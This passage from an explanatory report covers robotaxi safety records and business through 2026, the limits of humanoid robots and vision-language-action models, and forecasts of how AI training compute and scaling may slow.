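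Cruise got further than either. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over, as it usually did after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying, among other things, that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped its service nationwide. GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

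### The services in 2026

Waymo was still tiny by the time forecasters had expected mass deployment. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* reports that its cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, but only 65,000 without them between January 2019 and September 2020. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo now adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter. At that rate, it covers 65,000 miles in about three hours.

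| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| Early 2026 | more than 500,000 |

The first and third figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the others from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which counts 15 markets. eWeek calculated that Waymo could pass a million rides a week by early 2026 if growth continued at the same rate, but it reached about half of that. Growth hasn't stopped, though. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, a record for the state.

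Regulators have found a series of faults in the same period. Companies usually carry out these recalls by updating the software.

- *School buses.* Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had passed stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened a new inquiry in November 2026. Most of the violations had happened after the supposed remedy.
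- *Floods.* NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.
- *Roadworks.* Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars because some had driven into construction zones. It resumed in the summer. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway driving in other states too.

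Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one over how they respond to hand signals from police. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The cars continued to operate on ordinary streets.

Tesla's service is much smaller. It began paid rides in Austin in September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reports that within hours NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla had decided that the car met federal standards written for human drivers. Tesla also uses Model Y cars, some with a safety monitor. In October NHTSA confirmed that it was reviewing complaints about speeding in school zones, and Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under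 lupp* estimates that a full investigation could cover about 1,000 vehicles of both types.

In China, Baidu reported in autumn 2025 that its Apollo Go service was giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, as many as Waymo had given that April. Pony.ai, a smaller competitor, had more than 1,100 robotaxis at the end of the year. Both figures come from the companies themselves. China has no public crash-by-crash record like the one NHTSA requires in the United States, so nobody outside the companies can compare their safety with Waymo's.

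### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

The best peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human driver. Waymo's own safety researchers, Kristofer Kusano and five colleagues, published it in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and compared them, regardless of fault, with police-reported human crashes in the same areas, adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. They also had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, the largest reduction, and 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

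Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, but the new total has not been peer reviewed. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, a difference far too large to be chance. An earlier study by Kusano's team found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over only 7.1 million miles. The reduction is now 82 per cent, so Waymo has kept its advantage over a much greater distance.

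Waymo's cars are new, while the human average includes old cars without modern safety equipment, so researchers at the insurer Swiss Re and at Waymo used insurance claims to compare Waymo with drivers of the latest cars as well as with all human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over the 25.3 million miles they studied, Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human drivers and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the latest cars. The human average also includes drunk and distracted people, so a careful, sober driver would compare better with Waymo than these figures suggest.

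Independent studies are less precise. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared matched accidents involving automated and human-driven vehicles in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). They found accidents less likely with automation in most situations, but more likely at dawn and dusk and during turns. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses crash reports from every company required to file them and finds a mix of crash types consistent with Waymo's results. It lacks mileage data, so it can't measure how often any company's cars crash.

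Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At least two people had died by the end of 2025 in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a row of stopped cars, one of them a Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a stopped Waymo, and another driver then hit him. The Waymo cars don't appear to have been at fault, but RAND's human rate counts all deaths, so these are included for comparison. At that rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. With two deaths over that distance, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, twice the human rate. The large fall in serious injuries makes a low death rate likely but doesn't prove it.

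Waymo's comparison also uses a human baseline for surface streets, so it is weak evidence about freeways, where the cars have had the most trouble. It also leaves out the newer cities and any disruption that doesn't involve a crash. In December 2025 a substation fire put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars had instructions to treat a dead light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many froze and requested remote help faster than staff could provide it. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Cars with the same software can all fail at once, whereas thousands of human drivers would have made different mistakes at different times.

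### Money, abilities and use

Funding for self-driving cars fell unevenly after 2018, and investors abandoned whole companies. Even Waymo cut about 200 jobs in early 2023 and set aside its work on lorries. But Waymo's cars improved throughout, and the number of driverless rides rose from almost nothing. San Francisco lost Cruise's robotaxis in 2023 but kept Waymo's. The episode was too uneven to call a winter, because funding reversed for much of the industry while the best system kept improving.

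Physical danger, law and cost all contributed to the closures. Uber's and Cruise's accidents came from software errors that could be harmless in a chatbot, and California ended Cruise's service in the state with a single order. Argo, which had neither problem, closed because its owners didn't want to pay for several more years of work.

The survivors had richer or more patient owners. Alphabet, which owns Google and Waymo, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, while GM made $6 billion. Waymo also raised money from outside investors. Its first such round raised $2.25 billion in March 2020, and later rounds raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. Baidu could likewise fund Apollo Go from its search business.

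Waymo still depends on that patience. GSMinfo puts its yearly revenue at more than $350 million but says it makes no profit. Hubbard says Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger.

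## Humanoid and general-purpose robots

A general-purpose robot is a machine that could do many kinds of manual work. Unlike a robotaxi, which has to avoid contact with objects, it has to handle them all day with roughly the right force. Many companies build such robots as humanoids, with two arms and usually two legs, so that they fit into places designed for people.

### Why hands are harder than words

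Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these abilities, so people see and move without effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and perhaps not so difficult in itself. This explanation is hard to test, but it is a good reason not to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it feels to a person.

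The observation no longer holds for running, though robots' hands have improved much less. ifeng's *“不想打工”的人形机器人，在仓库里吃灰* (2026) reports that a humanoid ran a half marathon in Beijing in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. The best 100-metre time at robot games that August was 9.32 seconds, down from 21.50 at the first games.

One reason is touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, some of which detect the vibrations of an object starting to slip.

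Cameras are a poor substitute for touch because small errors in position can cause large errors in force. Suppose a robot grips a glass, and its fingers and the glass together compress by one millimetre for every 50 newtons of force. If the robot misjudges the width of the glass by half a millimetre, its grip is wrong by 25 newtons, about the weight of 2.5 kilograms.

Robot hands also wear out. One that grasps something every ten seconds for 16 hours a day closes about 2.1 million times a year, and a jointed finger has to fit its moving parts into very little space. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry. Most robot hands still have two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

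### The 100,000-year data gap

Large AI models learned language from text that people had already put online. There is no comparable record of movement. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, put a number on the difference. Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large model. One can roughly reproduce the figure from text alone:

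1. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, day and night, gets through 240 × 525,600 ≈ 126 million words a year.
2. In 100,000 years that makes 12.6 trillion words, or about 17 trillion tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. Meta reported using more than 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024.
3. The largest set of robot data that Goldberg knew of, with video and the matching motor movements, contained about one year of activity. Many robots working at once had produced it in less than a year.
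4. At one year of data per year, collecting 100,000 years of data takes 100,000 years.

The last step assumes that collection never speeds up. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. Ten thousand robots running day and night would collect that much in ten years.

The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of movement as a language model needs hours of reading, which nobody has shown. TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, gives an industry estimate of 100 million hours needed and 500,000 available. That is a 200-fold gap instead of a 100,000-fold one, though both estimates of the hours needed are guesses.

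The data must be varied as well as plentiful. Ambi's machines have recorded 22 years of work in four years, far more than the dataset in step 3, but all of it comes from handling parcels. Goldberg uses the figure of 100,000 years to argue that recording people as they steer robots by remote control will not be enough, rather than as a forecast. He expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually.

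### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up. It works in a loop:

1. *Input.* The model receives images from the robot's cameras, the current positions of its joints, and an instruction such as "put away the dishes". It cuts the images into patches and the text into tokens, and turns each piece into a list of numbers.
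2. *Subtask.* The main network, which first learned from images and text on the web, writes down what to do next, such as "pick up the plate".
3. *Movement.* A smaller part of the model, the action expert, starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a short series of target positions. If a joint's random starting value is 80 degrees and the right target is 30, ten equal steps change it by 5 degrees each.
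4. *Motors.* Ordinary control software compares each target with the joint's actual position and drives the motors to close the gap. The cameras then take new pictures.

In symbols, the probability of a subtask s and a movement a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ, is

P(s, a | o, ℓ) = P(s | o, ℓ) × P(a | o, s)

The movement depends on the subtask and not directly on the original instruction, so the two parts can learn from different data. The formula also shows why long chores are hard. If the model picks the right subtask 95 per cent of the time and then carries it out correctly 90 per cent of the time, each step succeeds about 86 per cent of the time. A ten-step chore then succeeds only about 21 per cent of the time, unless the robot notices its mistakes and tries again.

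π0.5 learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots in homes, and 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other robots and the web. The robot could still do cleaning jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes in the kitchens and bedrooms of homes it had never been in. This is good evidence against taking Goldberg's gap literally, because some of what a robot needs to learn can come from data that contains no robot movements.

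### Tests with unfamiliar objects and instructions

Later tests by other researchers show how uneven these abilities are. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compared π0.5 with two other systems on a real robot, five times on each task. The last column shows the paper's own system.

| Kind of instruction | Example | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
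| Names the object | Put the eggplant on the plate | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needs general knowledge | Pick the ingredient for ratatouille | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needs a comparison or condition | Pick the smallest object | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

π0.5 could pick up the eggplant when the instruction named it, so its failure on the ratatouille task probably came from the instruction and not from the arm. Twenty attempts say little about reliability, though. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 86 per cent, and few factories could use a machine that drops one part in seven.

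Robots also struggle with new objects. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested models on four household tasks, including folding shorts and unzipping a bag. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded about 72 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and about 58 per cent with objects it had not seen. ACT, a smaller network that learns only from demonstrations of the task at hand, fell from 48 per cent to 5. Broad training seems to have helped π0, but it isn't sufficient, since two other broadly trained models succeeded only about 13 per cent of the time in familiar conditions.

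Humanoids do worse than simple robot arms. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a set of tests on real robots at many sites, gave each model 100 demonstrations per task. On the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, no model completed any of the five tasks. On average, the models got between 13 and 23 per cent of the way through a task. A model that did well on one kind of robot often did badly on another.

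*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested general robot models in simulation. None succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on any task, and none could find an object that had gone out of sight, because the models cannot use what they saw earlier.

A general AI model with no special training in movement can already compete with these robot models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, averaged 22.5 per cent on a set of robot tasks called RoboDojo, about three points more than the best publicly available robot model. It succeeded 60 per cent of the time on a pushing task that almost every robot model failed, but it never succeeded on another task that one robot model completed 90 per cent of the time. It was also worse at precise and long tasks. Progress in large AI models therefore carries over to robots, but it has not yet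 made them reliable.

### Brooks's argument and the replies

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. He argues that the successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language depended on engineers first putting the data into a form that preserved what people need. People often credit these successes to end-to-end learning, in which a network learns to get from raw input to final output by itself. But speech systems, for example, work on sound that software has split into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone networks. Nobody has an established way to record touch, store it and play it back. Figure and Tesla nevertheless plan to train their humanoids on videos of people's hands, which show positions but not forces. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

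He also thinks robots learn the wrong thing. Most learn to go straight from what they sense now to what they do now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. The subtasks in π0.5 partly address this, but they don't involve touch.

His argument is strongest for tasks such as buttoning a shirt and weaker for handling soft objects, where small errors matter less. Brooks himself quotes a colleague who says that a robot can fold towels without a sense of touch, because an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light her match, though she had a lifetime of experience with touch. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his present company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

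Goldberg's editorial appeared about a month before Brooks's essay, so it isn't a reply to it, but it covers the main alternatives to video:

- *Simulation* works well for walking, flying and backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects, because friction and the slight bending of surfaces are very hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can mean a dropped glass.
- *Teleoperation* means that a person steers the robot while a computer records every joint. It yields real movements, but slowly. Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation, describes a training centre in Liuzhou where a novice gets one usable movement in 300 attempts and an experienced trainer one in 50.
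- *Fleet data* come from robots that are already at work, such as Waymo's cars and Ambi's sorting machines. Ambi's machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help out.
- *Engineered skills* combine learning with older methods based on geometry and physics, which engineers can test one part at a time. Goldberg recommends starting here, because it makes robots reliable enough for customers, whose work then produces fleet data.

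Data from robot fleets are the best answer to Brooks, since a working robot with force sensors can record what a video leaves out. But a fleet learns only from jobs that someone already pays to have robots do, and engineers often make those jobs easier first. For example, Brooks notes that shippers have moved to soft packaging, which suction cups can grip easily.

The two men's views are closer to each other's than to the optimists'. In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg agrees that robotics may have lost its way. The Robot Report contrasts him with Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to replace factory workers, or even perform surgery, within a few years.

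### Rethink Robotics and the Chinese boom

Brooks has already been through one boom in such robots. He founded Rethink Robotics in 2008, and it sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, which had a screen for a face but no legs. Rethink designed them to work safely beside people, who could teach them by guiding their arms. Investors put in about $150 million. Baxter's springy joints made it safe but too imprecise for many factory jobs, and Rethink closed in October 2018 after a planned sale fell through. The market for robots that work beside people survived, and plainer robot arms from competitors such as Universal Robots continued to sell.

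The present boom in humanoids is mostly Chinese. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, warned that companies were crowding into humanoids before the technology and the business models were ready. It counted more than 150 makers. Khaleej Times reports that governments in China nevertheless spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related equipment in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. The United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026.

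The market research firm IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) gives more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026, including 16,000 in the third quarter.

### Who buys the robots

Most of these humanoid robots don't do manual work. The percentages below are from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and the numbers of robots are calculated from its total of 22,000.

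| Use, first half of 2026 | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and producing training data | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | about 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing | 5% | 1,100 |

Even the 4,000 or so robots in factories and warehouses are not all doing enough work to justify their cost, since IT之家 reports that these uses were still at the trial stage in the third quarter. Service robots are further along. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, though robots that greet visitors are close to being exhibits. Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily operation, fetching medicines in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports Galbot's claim that they succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

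WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a rival count by Smart Analytics Global with very different results. The firm found 19,100 shipments in the same six months and put more than 70 per cent of them in "industrial and commercial applications". The two firms probably define the categories differently, since a robot rented out to dance is also in commercial use.

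Evidence about individual buyers fits Counterpoint's figures better. Huxiu's *具身机器人的万亿狂欢，在等待工厂的一张复购单* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the 5,511 humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025 went to universities, research institutes and company laboratories. State Grid, China's main electricity network operator, plans to buy about 8,500 robots for dangerous work, but only 500 are humanoids and the rest are robot dogs and two-armed machines.

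The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025, according to ifeng. Cheaper production explains much of the drop, but demand for robot performances also seems to have weakened. Renting a humanoid cost about 20,000 yuan a day in early 2025 but only a few thousand in 2026, when many were switched on for fewer than ten days a month.

A low price alone doesn't make a slow robot worth buying. TV Azteca reports that humanoids work at about 20 per cent of a human worker's speed. If we guess that a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, a robot on the same shift does 20,000 yuan's worth of work a year and takes more than eight years to pay for itself, not counting repairs. Running it for three shifts a day cuts that to just under three years, if its hands last that long.

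Investors have already lowered their valuations of some of these companies. Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in Shanghai, 19 August 2026, then lost more than half their peak value around the time of the wider fall in AI shares. Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) reports that revenue rose by 56 per cent in the first nine months, while profit before one-off items fell by 19 per cent. Some private robot companies have had their valuations cut by 30 to 50 per cent.

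A few humanoid makers had failed even before that. Aldebaran, the French maker of the small humanoids NAO and Pepper, went bankrupt in 2025, and the American start-up K-Scale Labs closed the same year. More closures are likely in China. The industry ministry there expects companies to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, but Counterpoint Research expects them to ship about half as many worldwide. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, conceded in August that his company had not yet worked out how to make humanoids truly useful, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Unitree’s Humanoids Have a Long March to Usefulness*. He still expects them to reach a mass market within ten years.

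## Large AI models: whether the growth in computing power can continue

GPT-6 Astra could compete with specialised robot models because OpenAI had trained it with enormous amounts of other data and computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or about a thousandfold every four and a half years. It can't grow at that rate for ever. How much progress would slow without that growth depends on how far developers can replace computing power with other things.

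### The scaling law in numbers

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a fuller version of the earlier formula to the results, with the size of the network and the amount of text in place of compute:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's average prediction error, or loss, per token. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
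- N is the number of weights in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is again the error that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue.
- A/N^a is the error that comes from having too small a network, and B/D^b is the error that comes from having too little text. A, B, a and b are constants.

Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by about 3.16, the square root of ten.

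| Training compute | Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss (L) | Fall in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.133 | |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 32 billion | 630 billion | 0.109 | 0.204 | 2.003 | 0.130 |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.912 | 0.092 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 320 billion | 6.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.107 | 1.847 | 0.065 |
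| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.034 | 0.077 | 1.801 | 0.046 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 29 per cent of the remaining avoidable error. The last step in the table takes a thousand times as much extra compute as the first but reduces the error by only about a third as much. The constants come from one text collection and one kind of network, so the table shows the shape of the curve, not the error of any present model.

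### Why a small fall in error can matter a lot

One mistake can ruin a task of many steps, as with a robot's chores. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 2 per cent of steps would complete a 100-step task 13 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent it would succeed 37 per cent of the time, and at half a per cent, 61 per cent. Each halving of the mistake rate roughly doubles the longest task the model can complete half the time, from 34 steps to 69 and then 138. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one, but it shows how steady progress on single steps can produce an exponentially growing time horizon.

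The average error also doesn't show which predictions improved. Any model predicts the end of a common phrase well, so most of what remains to learn is rare, such as a fact or technique that appears once in a hundred billion tokens. A slightly lower average can mean that a model has learned many such things.

OpenAI published its own figures on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of successive models on a fixed sample of the company's code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully by writing out intermediate steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became much more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. The scaling law therefore forecasts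 L fairly well but is little help in predicting what a model with a given L can do. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI also concedes that the lowest achievable loss, E, is unknown, so no one can tell how close its models are to it.

### Money, construction time and chips

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out what the recent pace would cost. The figures for later years are projections from spring 2025.

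| Year | Training system | Operations in one training run | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 2 × 10^25 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 3 × 10^26 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 4 × 10^27 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | | 5 × 10^28 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | | | $770 billion |

The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Most of that growth came from spending, which rose about 2.35-fold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov considers a $140 billion training system borderline plausible and a $770 billion one impossible unless AI has first become a transformative commercial success. If spending levels off, compute will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expects between 2022 and 2028 would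 then take another 22 years.

Readers of Nesov's essay disputed the figure of 1.4. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, which could make data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov replied that a saving of 60 per cent happens only once and shortens the 22 years by less than three. Another reader based an estimate on factories instead of budgets, expecting chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold. Together these give growth of 1.56-fold a year, which would still be a sharp slowdown.

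In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI predicted a slowdown for a different reason, the time it takes to build things. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately and buy $1 billion worth in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. At around $300 billion, a new factory for advanced chips becomes necessary, which takes four to five years. Longer construction also delays investors' decisions, because they want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. OpenAI's stock of computing equipment was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but with the delays that would take until around 2035.

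The estimate of one year is uncertain. Later in the same analysis, eight months is the expected figure and four months is considered possible, and xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in 122 days. The electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, the next tenfold increase in computing power needs more than a gigawatt, and large American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

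A slowdown in the growth of computing equipment would also affect training runs only after a delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, and it could raise that share for a while. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, attributed part of the fivefold annual growth in training compute to longer training runs. Companies can't keep lengthening runs, because they want to release products. Without that lengthening, Sevilla and Edelman expected training compute to grow 2.5- to threefold a year, but they still expected a run of 10^29 operations by 2030. If that is a thousand times the size of the runs of 2025, as they said, it requires fourfold growth a year, so companies would have to devote a larger share of their chips to a single model.

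No slowdown is visible yet in the world's total supply of AI computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that this supply is growing 3.3-fold a year. In both forecasts, the worst of the slowdown comes after 2028. Whether investors will keep paying until then is a separate question.

### Running out of text

By the scaling law, a larger network is of limited use without more text. Hoffmann's team found that about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of compute. Many recent models need more, because they are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. This saves compute but takes more text for each active weight. Nesov puts the best ratio at perhaps 240 tokens per active weight for a model that uses one part in 32 at a time. Since compute C is 6 × N × D and N is D/240, the text required is

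D = √(40 × C)

The number of training tokens, D, is 400 trillion for the 4 × 10^27 operations of 2026 and about 1,400 trillion for the 5 × 10^28 of 2028. The largest training sets that companies had disclosed by spring 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before low-quality text was removed.

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. In one experiment that Nesov cites, five passes over a collection were nearly as good as five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Such repetition would almost meet the need for text in 2026 but not in 2028. However, the experiment used far smaller collections than companies do. Huge collections may already repeat the same ideas in different words, in which case further passes would help less.

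People learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of this amount of text, so better methods of learning must exist, though nobody knows when researchers will find them. Researchers disagree about how much of the recent progress came from the data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that finds most improvements in method have let developers get more out of the same data. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who attributes most of those improvements to better data. If Millidge is right, a shortage of good data would slow improvements in algorithms as well as the growth of models.

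### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned such a slowdown into dates. Their model works like this:

1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, M × C, where C is training compute and M is a multiplier for better algorithms. If M doubles, developers get the same model from half the compute.
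2. Researchers improve M by running experiments, which also take compute. Easy ideas run out, so M keeps growing steadily only if experimental compute keeps growing. In the long run, M grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find.
3. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at the rate g, then

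growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1 per cent. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold and doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's measurements for 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

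To check that γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in a family use the same algorithms. A single slope accounted for 91 per cent of the variation, and for 95 per cent after they corrected for models trained on too little text for their size. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top.

They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests, because this harder milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it has to happen during the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays are much longer. A one-week horizon at 50 per cent success, for example, arrives seven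 years late instead of two. Treating human researchers as a separate input makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The model's main weakness is that compute and time horizons both grew steadily for six years, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the time horizons just as well. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up research without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and their dates hold only as long as AI doesn't speed up research in that way.

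### Better algorithms and more computation at use

Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The best-known estimate is a threefold reduction a year, Whitfill's is 3.5-fold, and one from 2026 that covers every stage of training is tenfold. The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

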